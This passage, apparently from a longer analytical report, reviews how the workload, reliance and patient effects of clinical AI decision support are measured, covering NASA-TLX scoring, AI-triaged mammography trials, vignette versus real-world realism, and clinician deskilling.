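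Measures of workload can move in opposite directions. A warning beside a breathless woman's diagnosis might add two minutes to her case but make the decision feel easier, because it gives the doctor a reason to order a scan. If software cleared all the easy cases, doctors would see fewer patients, but the remaining cases would take longer on average and feel harder.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies. In one, radiologists' reading time for prostate MRI scans rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes when they used AI, at least for complex cases, but the effort they reported did not change significantly. A hospital that asked them only about effort would probably have missed the delay.

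### Asking clinicians how hard the work was

The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA developed for aviation. Sixteen of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed used it or a version of it. It has six items, each rated from 0 to 100. Suppose a clinician fills it in after a set of cases:

| Item | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
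| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and remembering the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took, such as clicking and scrolling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the clinician felt | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How successful the clinician felt, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the clinician had to work to do that well | 65 | 3 | 195 |
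| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the clinician felt | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 920 |

The simple average is 300/6, or 50. To get the weights, the clinician picks the item from each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to the workload. Here the clinician picked mental demand in all five of its pairs and physical demand in none. The weighted score is 920/15, or 61.3.

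Both scores describe the same clinician doing the same work. A hospital that compared a weighted 61 from one product's study with an unweighted 50 from another's could therefore see a difference where there was none. The weights also change how much an improvement affects the score. If a new display lowered time pressure from 60 to 45, the unweighted score would fall by 2.5 points and the weighted score by 4.

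The performance item is easy to get wrong because a high rating means the clinician did badly. A clinician who felt very successful might mark 90 instead of 10, which would raise the simple average by 13 points. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, printed a reminder of the scale's direction on their form. Even when clinicians read the item correctly, it measures how well they think they did, so an AI that makes them overconfident will lower their workload score even if they work as hard as before.

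Clinicians also answer from memory. If they fill in the form after five cases, one difficult patient may dominate the rating, and the rating can't show whether they concentrated their effort on the cases with low agreement or spread it evenly. Asking after every case would solve this, but answering six extra questions per patient would add to their workload.

Workload scores also depend on who answers the survey. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a note-writing tool in emergency departments, the average workload score fell from 72.1 to 31.9. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the survey before the tool arrived and 15 afterwards, and most of them were different people. All 15 were active users, so the second survey left out anyone who had tried the tool and given up on it.

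Many researchers shorten the questionnaire, which makes scores harder to compare. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* used only mental demand, temporal demand and effort. Gong and colleagues report that its score fell from 221 to 118. These figures make sense only as sums of the three ratings, which would average about 74 before and 39 after. They give the reduction as 60.7% in some places and 46.6% in another, but only 46.6% fits the scores.

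No fixed number of points marks a difference that matters. According to *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found that the middle half of scores in medical studies lay between 39 and 61. A fall from 61 to 39 would therefore move a task from the more demanding group to the less demanding one, while a fall of five points might not be noticeable. A hospital could get a better basis for comparison by asking its own staff to rate an ordinary shift and a bad one. If those scores were 20 points apart, a display that lowered the score by five points would make a quarter of that difference.

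### Measures that don't rely on memory

To measure spare attention, researchers can give clinicians a secondary task, such as pressing a pedal whenever they hear a tone. If clinicians respond more slowly or miss more tones with a new display, the display is probably taking more of their attention. But the tones also take attention, and some clinicians will neglect the tones while others neglect the patient. This makes the method hard to justify in a real emergency department.

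*Evaluating the efficiency and ergonomics of a novel smart surgical lighting system* avoided the pedal by using a "passive oddball" test with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. People hear a repeated sound with an occasional different one and don't have to respond. The brain's response to the odd sound tends to be weaker when the main task takes more attention. But the test needs electrodes and many repetitions, so it can't easily measure how hard someone worked on one patient.

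Eye trackers can record whether a doctor looked at "9 of 10 runs agreed" and for how long, but not whether the doctor understood it. A long look could mean careful thought or confusion. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they respond much more strongly to light, so researchers comparing a bright display with a dark one could easily mistake the effect of brightness for a difference in effort.

Hospital record systems log when people open and close a case, which gives researchers a lot of data at almost no cost. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, used such logs for 441,276 readings of mammograms in Norway. The times ranged from 0 seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes. The zeros were recording errors, and the team assumed that anyone who took more than ten minutes had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out. Dropping both groups,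 0.6% of all readings, cut the average from 48 to 41 seconds and left the median at 25 seconds.

The same team then used a full minute per reading in its estimates, because some of the work happens outside the logged interval. Similarly, a log of the breathless woman's case would show that the doctor closed the AI's answer after eight seconds, but not that the doctor then spent five minutes discussing it with a colleague.

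### What a check costs and what it catches

The invented set of 1,000 answers gives a rough price for checking. The model gets 200 answers wrong, and the software attaches a low-agreement warning to 180 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose that each check takes two minutes and always reveals an error if there is one:

| What the doctor checks | Minutes | Errors caught | Minutes per error caught |
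|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | – |
| The 180 answers with warnings | 360 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 180 answers picked at random | 360 | 36 | 10 |
| All 1,000 answers | 2,000 | 200 | 10 |

The warnings make each minute of checking almost three times as productive. A doctor who has dealt with the warnings and then checks the other 820 answers will need another 1,640 minutes to find the remaining 100 errors, or about 16 minutes for each. That may still be worth it if the errors are missed heart attacks, but probably not if they are minor and patients are waiting.

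In practice, checking takes more time and catches fewer errors. If doctors take five seconds to read each label, that adds 83 minutes over the 1,000 answers. If a two-minute check reveals only 60% of errors, checking the warnings catches 60 errors instead of 100. Some of the 80 needless warnings will also lead doctors to abandon a right answer. If one in ten does, the gain shrinks by another eight answers. The 360 minutes average only 22 seconds per patient across all 1,000, but doctors must spend them in two-minute blocks, which are hard to fit into consultations as short as those in the Kenyan clinics.

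With the better model from the earlier example, only 25 of the 120 warnings flag real errors. Checking all 120 would take 240 minutes, or 9.6 minutes per error caught. The total work is smaller, but about four in five warnings would be false alarms, and a doctor might reasonably start to skip them.

This is why a fall in workload is hard to interpret. Suppose doctors used to check every answer, but spend only 360 minutes on checks after a hospital adds the signal. They may be checking the 180 answers with warnings, or they may have become less diligent and now check 180 answers more or less at random. Both take the same time and could feel like the same effort, but doctors can catch 100 errors by checking the answers with warnings and only 36 by checking at random.

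To tell these apart, researchers need to know how often doctors followed wrong advice and how many of their final answers were right. They should also time answers with high and low agreement separately. If doctors are using the signal to direct their effort, they should spend less time on answers with high agreement and more on those with low agreement, and the average time may hardly change. If they have stopped scrutinizing the answers, they will probably spend less time on both.

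Doctors who used to check everything and now check only the warnings are directing their effort well, but they will miss 100 errors they could have caught, all in advice that has high agreement. Any harm from a lower workload is therefore likely to appear first in how often doctors follow wrong advice that has high agreement.

### A display that felt easier to use

Zhu and colleagues measured felt effort, time and accuracy together. Their software, AICare, predicts either the risk that a patient with end-stage kidney disease will die within a year or the risk of preterm birth. It charts the risk over time, lists the test results that influenced the prediction and adds a summary written by a language model. It gives clinicians something to check the prediction against, as a consistency signal would, though it doesn't show one.

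Sixteen clinicians at three hospital departments in China each assessed five past patients with AICare and five without it. Roughly half used AICare first. After each set of five, the clinicians filled in the NASA-TLX, and their workload score was the simple average of its six items.

| | Without AICare | With AICare | Clinicians measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt effort (NASA-TLX) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 |
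| Seconds per case | 113 | 118 | 12 |
| Right assessments | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 16 |

The differences in time and accuracy could easily be due to chance. The paper reports the fall in felt effort as statistically significant (p = 0.023), but this seems to depend on the choice of test. The reported effect size (a partial eta squared of 0.182) implies a p-value of about 0.09 for an ordinary comparison of average scores, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from roughly −1 to 13 points. The researchers probably calculated the p-value from ranks and the effect size from the scores. The study therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that AICare made the work feel easier.

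The AI's predictions also may not be the reason workload fell. Without AICare, clinicians worked from a static summary of the same records, with no interactive charts, so better charts alone might have made the work feel easier. Part of the fall could come from the performance item, since clinicians became more confident and may have rated themselves as more successful.

The results for senior and junior clinicians show why felt effort needs to be read alongside other measures. Felt effort fell by similar amounts in both groups, 6.0 points for seniors and 5.8 for juniors, although Zhu and colleagues describe the reduction as particularly pronounced among juniors. With AICare, seniors took longer per case (132 seconds, compared with 114 without it), while juniors took less time (75 seconds compared with 111). Seniors also inspected points on the risk chart more than three times as often as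 juniors did. Seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, while juniors' accuracy fell from 73% to 60%.

The seniors seem to have directed their effort better, while the juniors seem to have stopped checking the advice, yet perceived effort fell by almost the same amount in both groups. The evidence is very thin, because only three juniors were timed and their accuracy fell by just two answers out of 15. It is also unclear how the clinicians were grouped. The paper defines juniors as having at most five years' experience, but the accuracy analysis counts three juniors when only one of its eight clinicians fits that definition.

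### Alerts and other decision support

Software that interrupts people can make their work harder. Gong and colleagues describe a study of 40 clinicians and nurses in a paediatric emergency department that introduced AI sepsis alerts. Their average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 43 to 57, even though they rated their trust in the system fairly high, at 3.8 out of 5.

Alert burden is the work that alerts create, which depends on how many there are, how long each takes and how many are unnecessary. The review attributes the higher score to alert fatigue and the burden of verifying AI output. That is plausible, but none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with a validated instrument, so other changes in the department could be responsible.

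Decision support that helps with a task already under way has had better results. In a randomised simulation with 44 physicians and nurses, also in the review, the average workload score was 57.1 with software that guided massive blood transfusions and 64.5 with paper guidance. In another, with 32 paediatric physicians, mental demand fell by almost half. But Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on decision support as very low, because the tools differ so much and the results are inconsistent.

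*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* compared assessments in which clinicians had an AI-generated report with assessments based on ordinary referral information. On a modified five-item scale from 0 to 6, the average workload was 3.5 with the report and 3.9 without it, equivalent to about 58 and 65 out of 100. Clinicians felt less hurried and reported less mental demand, but they didn't report working significantly less hard or feeling more successful, a difference that the average alone would have hidden.

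None of these scores includes all the work that AI creates. Strong and colleagues describe "hidden work" that measures of speed can miss, such as settling disagreements with the AI, recording why a clinician overruled it and explaining its behaviour to colleagues or patients. A doctor who rejects "pneumonia, 9 of 10 runs agreed" may feel obliged to justify the decision with a paragraph in the notes, which accepting the answer would not require. If so, high agreement between runs adds to the work of rejecting advice, as well as making doctors less inclined to reject it.

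### Fewer readings in Swedish mammography

The largest measured saving comes from a trial in which an AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, randomly assigned women either to this procedure or to one in which software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 to 10.

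In interim results from about 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44.3%. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, found almost the same reduction in the whole trial of about 106,000 women (61,248 readings compared with 109,692). Radiologists using AI also found more cancers (338 compared with 262).

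A lower workload could have meant that radiologists missed more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of these rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for being no worse but doesn't establish an improvement. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

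The radiologists in the AI group did fewer readings and found more cancers, which is good evidence that the AI directed effort to where it was needed. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the triage and how much from the marks on the images, since the AI group had both.

However, Lång and colleagues defined workload as the number of readings, including those at meetings where radiologists discuss difficult cases, so the 44% reduction doesn't measure time saved. The saving in time is likely to be smaller, because most of the eliminated readings were second readings of low-risk mammograms, which are probably quicker than average. The work could even have felt harder, because one radiologist was now solely responsible for clearing most of the women.

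The Norwegian figures can be used to estimate roughly how many hours were saved. Across the whole trial, the AI group had 48,444 fewer readings, which would save about 807 hours at one minute each, or about 552 hours at the logged average of 41 seconds. The AI group also had 83 more recalls, in which a woman comes back for further tests. That difference may be due to chance, but if each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, it would use up 83 of the hours saved.

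Even a large cut in readings may free only a small part of a radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues estimated that reading screening mammograms makes up 9% of radiologists' work at Norwegian breast centres. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every woman, this would fall to 4.5%. By the same estimates, extra recalls would cancel the saving if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to a little under 5%.

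*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a 33.5% reduction in reading workload in Denmark, and notes that the size of such reductions depends on the AI tool and where it is used in the screening process.

An emergency department has less to gain in this way. The Swedish programme could drop a second reading, and the software did so without anyone having to interpret the score. The breathless woman may have only one doctor, who has to examine her whatever the software shows. A consistency signal can save time there only if doctors already check most of the AI's answers. If they check few, a signal that works as intended will add to their work.

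## Why results from simulated cases may not hold in the clinic

The share of AI answers that doctors already check is one of many things that can differ between a vignette study and an emergency department. The fifth premise is that a signal's benefit survives those differences. "Realism" is too vague a word for judging this, because a study can copy the clinic closely in one respect and hardly at all in another. It has at least seven parts:

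| Part of realism | Typical vignette study | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | A few hard cases with a clear answer | Whoever comes in |
| Wrong advice | Up to half of all advice | Perhaps one answer in ten or twenty |
| Consequences | None for any patient | Harm to the patient, blame for the doctor |
| Time pressure | Mild | Often severe |
| Interruptions | Few | Many |
| Gathering information | The text supplies the facts | The doctor has to ask, examine and test |
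| Freedom to ignore the tool | The advice is usually on the screen | The doctor may never open it |

### How often the advice is wrong

Researchers put many errors into their vignettes because they would otherwise see too few. In Qazi and colleagues' trial of the traffic light, half the recommendations were wrong. Suppose a signal adds 15 percentage points to the share of right final answers when the advice is wrong. When the advice is right it costs 2 points, because needless warnings make some physicians drop good advice. If w is the share of advice that is wrong, the net gain is

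15w − 2(1 − w) = 17w − 2

| Share of advice that is wrong | Net effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50% | +6.5 |
| 20% | +1.4 |
| 10% | −0.3 |
| 5% | −1.2 |

The break-even point is an error rate of 2/17, or about 12%. A study with half its advice wrong would show a large gain, while a hospital whose software is wrong one time in ten would see a slight loss, even though physicians responded to each kind of advice the same way in both.

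At low error rates, the result depends heavily on the 2-point loss when the advice is right, which a vignette study measures poorly. With a margin of error of 5 points, the true loss could be 7 points, which would move the break-even error rate to 32%. The signal could even help slightly when the advice is right, which would make it worth having at any error rate. The break-even rate also depends on how harmful the errors are. With a 2-point loss, it falls to about 6% if the errors that the signal prevents are twice as harmful as the ones it causes.

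The formula assumes that physicians treat wrong advice the same way however rare it is, and they probably don't. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. Clinicians with good software may therefore catch fewer errors unaided than participants in a vignette study, so warnings would have more errors to help them catch. But most of the warnings they see will be needless, and they may stop reading them. The 15-point figure could therefore be too low or too high.

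### What radiologists miss when cancers are rare

The best evidence on rare errors comes from breast screening, where cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers still made up about 1% of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases were cancers.

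The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern is the prevalence effect, in which people want stronger evidence before they report a target that is rare.

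The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder for patients who seem real. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because 15 missed cancers out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44% for the miss rate.

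If clinicians miss more wrong advice when it is rare, as radiologists do with cancers, vignette studies in which wrong advice is more common than in the clinic will overstate how many errors clinicians catch. Some of the additional misses in the clinic would be reasonable, because doctors have less reason to suspect advice that is rarely wrong. Suppose a doctor notices an oddity in a recommendation that is three times as common in wrong advice as in right advice. If half of all advice is wrong, the recommendation has a 75% chance of being wrong, but if only a tenth is wrong, the chance is 25%.

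Training might offset part of the effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes students who missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when these made up a tenth of the images. In a field experiment on a crowdsourcing platform, the researchers kept cancerous cells at 20% of the images to be labelled but varied how common they were among the practice images, on which people got feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half the practice images showed one than when a fifth did. A hospital could similarly give clinicians practice cases with plenty of wrong advice. However, labelling cells is very different from judging a recommendation, and more suspicious clinicians would also reject more good advice.

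### Whether a test makes radiologists better or worse

Other studies conflict on whether clinicians perform better in the clinic or in the laboratory. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports that nine experienced radiologists performed significantly better when reading mammograms in the clinic than when rereading them for a study. They also differed less from one another in the clinic.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a fairly close match between readings in a test and in the clinic. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 mammograms they had previously reported. Agreement between the old and new readings was 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 when a separate group read one set twice under identical conditions. Overall accuracy was somewhat higher in the test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues note that in earlier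 studies with the opposite result, radiologists had extra images or computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic.

Part of the improvement in their own study may come from how they chose the cases. Five of the ten sets each contained ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed those readers' clinical detection rate at about 50%. The other five sets had fewer missed cancers. A reader who had missed some of those cancers through bad luck would tend to do better the second time, wherever the reading took place.

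These shifts matter less for comparing two displays than for estimating how well clinicians perform. If the laboratory makes everyone 5 points better, the difference between physicians who see the line "9 of 10 runs agreed" and those who don't stays the same. The comparison would be wrong only if the setting changed how physicians respond to that line, which none of these mammography studies tested.

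### The patients and what is at stake

The choice of patients in a vignette study can make the same software look good or bad. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* scored a sepsis system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 past patients before testing the system on physicians. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The experiment with physicians used only complex cases, where a physician who always followed the AI would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. A reader who saw only the experiment would therefore underrate the software for ordinary patients, while the overall score alone would overrate it for the hardest ones.

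Clinicians also say they would trust AI less for sicker patients. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at one American health system. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% said they would trust AI. That fell to 47% for a deteriorating patient, and to 44% for both a critically ill patient and an emergency patient without a diagnosis, like the breathless woman. If clinicians act on these attitudes, a study with stable patients will overstate how readily doctors take advice about her.

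Clinicians may not act on their survey answers, since the survey asked about hypothetical situations. Darla and colleagues took five of the clinicians through an imagined case of septic shock. The clinicians were sceptical about AI for routine steps, such as the first antibiotic, and more open to it for the complicated decisions later. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but trust may depend on how much help a doctor needs as well as how sick the patient is.

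The lack of consequences could bias a vignette result in either direction. A participant who knows that nobody will suffer may skip the check that a low-agreement label should prompt, or may overrule the AI more readily than a doctor who could have to defend that decision later. Agarwal and colleagues found that offering radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus made no significant difference, but that is a much weaker incentive than the risk that a patient might die.

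### Time pressure and interruptions

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They judged half the images under a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm from the time limit. It also led them to give up a correct estimate for a wrong one about 7% of the time. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time. A vignette study without time pressure could therefore understate both the help and the harm of AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier experiments on automation had conflicting results, and that in some of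 them people relied on automation less under time pressure.

The evidence on interruptions is less direct because it doesn't concern AI advice. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports that radiologists can be interrupted every 4 to 12 minutes, and cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. It seems likely that a doctor who is called away after reading "6 of 10 runs agreed" but before ordering the scan will sometimes forget to order it. If so, a study without interruptions overstates the value of warnings.

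### Finding the facts and opening the tool

A vignette includes the facts that matter, but in practice someone has to notice that a breathless woman has swollen ankles and type that in. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public, shows how much can be lost at this step. Language models given the full text of ten medical scenarios identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models to work through the scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used any source they liked. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure.

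Doctors know far better what to ask and what to report, so their loss should be much smaller. But a consistency signal can't reveal a missing fact, so a signal that ranks answers well on complete vignettes may do worse on hurried notes.

Clinicians who are free to choose how they use the tool may also use it for something other than a second opinion. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases. Those who could use a language model as they wished mostly looked up facts or sought confirmation, often scanning the answer for one supporting detail before moving on. They also disliked probabilistic language, so clinicians may respond poorly to a line about nine runs in ten.

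Some clinicians won't look at the advice. The registration of a simulation trial, *Impact and safety of AI in decision making in the ICU*, cites earlier research in which clinicians frequently ignored AI alerts. Ten of the 11 clinicians whom Darla and colleagues interviewed preferred the version of a mock alert that they could opt into, though the two versions also differed in other ways. If doctors open the advice for four patients in ten, and those patients resemble the rest, a gain of 6.5 points among those patients shrinks to 2.6 points across all patients, and any harm shrinks too. But those patients probably won't resemble the rest, because doctors have most reason to ask for help with complex cases, where the advice may be at its worst.

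### Is following advice the right thing to measure?

Making vignettes more lifelike may not be enough if the studies measure the wrong thing. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers have fallen into a "TRAP", their acronym for trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. All four measures assume that a clinician accepts or rejects an output that is itself the decision. The position paper gives four reasons why this misses much of what decision support is for:

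- Clinicians can follow part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it, without accepting it.
- The tool may have another role in practice. Advice that appears after the doctor has entered the order is superfluous, however persuasive it was in the study.
- The AI's task is often only part of the clinician's goal. A wrong diagnosis can still prompt a test that helps the patient.
- Clinicians find uses that nobody planned, such as showing an explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

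Suppose the software wrongly displays "pneumonia" with low agreement, and the doctor keeps heart failure as the diagnosis but orders the ultrasound an hour earlier. RSR counts this as a good refusal, the same as if the doctor had ignored the screen, so the score doesn't include the benefit to the patient of the earlier scan.

Controlled vignettes are useful because they have known right answers and enough errors to study. If one answer in 40 is falsely reassuring, researchers would need about 4,000 real patients to see 100 such answers, and someone would have to establish the true diagnosis for all 4,000. With real patients, they also couldn't add errors on purpose, as they can in vignettes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes researchers who want every evaluation to include good, mediocre and poor AI performance, to learn how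 people respond to failure before a real one occurs. Controlled cases are the obvious way to include all three.

This is a good defence of invented or selected cases, but it doesn't justify limiting physicians to "accept" and "reject". A vignette can let them order a scan, ask a colleague or write a diagnosis in their own words. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves suggest free-text diagnoses, and they would keep measures of trust and reliance where these fit the task, so the two sides disagree less than the paper's title implies.

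The sepsis experiment, which has the same lead author, shows what a broader measure can find. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, far more than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Those who saw less prescriptive advice did so in 42.9%. The researchers think weak advice probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. A score for agreement with the AI would have counted many of those improved decisions as rejected advice.

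### Between the vignette and the ward

High-fidelity simulation restores the physical examination, the bedside setting and some of the pressure of the clinic. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a mock intensive care unit where doctors assessed six sepsis patients, each played by a mannequin, while an experimenter acted as the nurse. The doctors reviewed the data and examined the mannequin before the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. An AI made recommendations, some of which were unsafe.

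Doctors in a similar study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, rejected unsafe recommendations 92% of the time and safe ones 29% of the time. That is much better than most of the vignette results, but the unsafe recommendations may have been easy to spot. In the eye-tracking study, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the researchers' "safe" and "unsafe" ratings. A simulation also needs a room, equipment and staff for every participant, so it produces few decisions. The doctors also still know that they are treating a mannequin.

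Seeded cases, like those Evans and colleagues used, go further because the clinician doesn't know which case is the test. The team gave old mammograms fictitious names and kept the reports out of the official record. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. A hospital could plant old scans together with the AI's real mistakes, and show the consistency signal on half of them. A precise result would take a long time, because fifty cases with wrong advice, split between two displays and read once each, would give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The method also suits images and slides much better than emergency medicine, where a patient can't be planted in the waiting room the way an old scan can be added to a reading list.

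In silent running, the software analyses real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees the output. Researchers later compare its answers with the final diagnoses, which the AI can't have influenced. This tests the first premise on real patients and their notes, and shows how often the software gives false reassurance or needless warnings. It can't show what a doctor would have done with the advice. Scoring the sepsis system on past patients used the same idea.

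Silent running and vignettes can be used together, the first to estimate the software's error rate and the second to measure the signal's effect for each kind of advice. The estimate of the error rate has to be fairly precise, though. If the software were wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 12%, which is barely narrow enough to show which side of the hypothetical break-even point the hospital is on.

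### What changes with repeated use

A study that lasts an afternoon would miss changes that take months, even if it were perfectly realistic. Clinicians' trust in the software may rise or fall, and they may stop noticing its warnings or lose some of the skill they need to overrule it.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tracked clinicians' trust over a single session. The pilot study had 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each accepted or rejected an AI recommendation in 21 consecutive vignettes, and the recommendation was wrong in 11 of them. After every vignette, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points.

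Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the right ones. Before getting feedback, they also rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but often accepted advice they trusted less.

The study shows little sign that the feedback taught participants to reject errors. After four right recommendations in a row, 28 of the 68 (41%) accepted the first wrong one, lower than the 50% for all wrong recommendations. Half the participants saw one series of vignettes and half saw another. Trust fell by about 0.06 points per vignette in the first series and hardly changed in the second. The series differed in their cases, in the order of later errors and in whether there was a 45-second limit, so the reason for the difference in trust is unclear.

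This is weak evidence about doctors because nurses don't ordinarily make all the diagnoses in primary care, nobody verified the participants' professions, and GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as its reference. Choudhury and colleagues also counted a decision as a rejection when the participant ran out of time, which happened 50 times. Excluding those decisions raises acceptance of wrong advice only slightly, to 52%.

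Evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after they have used it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

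The drop may have other causes, because the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods, detection may already have been falling, or the season may have affected it. These explanations are hard to rule out with only three months of data in each period.

A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

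| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Adjusting for which doctor had done each colonoscopy almost eliminated the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% (odds ratio 1.03).

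The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Pedersen and colleagues also had no separate comparison group, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A modest loss of skill therefore remains possible, but a large one looks less likely than it did after the Polish study alone.

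Lost skill would do the most harm when the software is wrong but nine of ten runs agree, because the consistency signal is then weakest and the doctor's own judgement is the main protection. The invented set of 1,000 answers contains 100 such errors, and a doctor who is right 75% of the time starts with the correct diagnosis on 75 of them. If months of AI use lowered that accuracy to 69%, the number would fall to 69.

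## Trials and field studies with real patients

Planted cases and silent running can't show whether patients do better. To find that out, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians use the software during care with similar patients whose clinicians don't. Three studies tried language models with real patients in outpatient clinics in Kenya and Nigeria in 2025, though in the Nigerian study nobody carried out the plans that health workers made with the AI. None of the three showed clinicians a consistency signal, so they test the fifth premise only for AI advice in general. If good advice rarely changes patients' outcomes, information about how stable the advice is probably won't change them much either.

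### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

The simplest trial would randomly assign each patient to care with or without AI advice. But a doctor who learned from the AI to check a breathless patient for swollen ankles would probably check the next patient's ankles too, even if that patient was assigned to care without AI. Researchers call this contamination. The comparison group gets part of the treatment, so the measured difference between the groups is too small. Suppose AI would cut treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, but the comparison group gets a fifth of that benefit. The researchers will then see 1.9% against 1.5%, and will need over 50% more patients to detect the difference.

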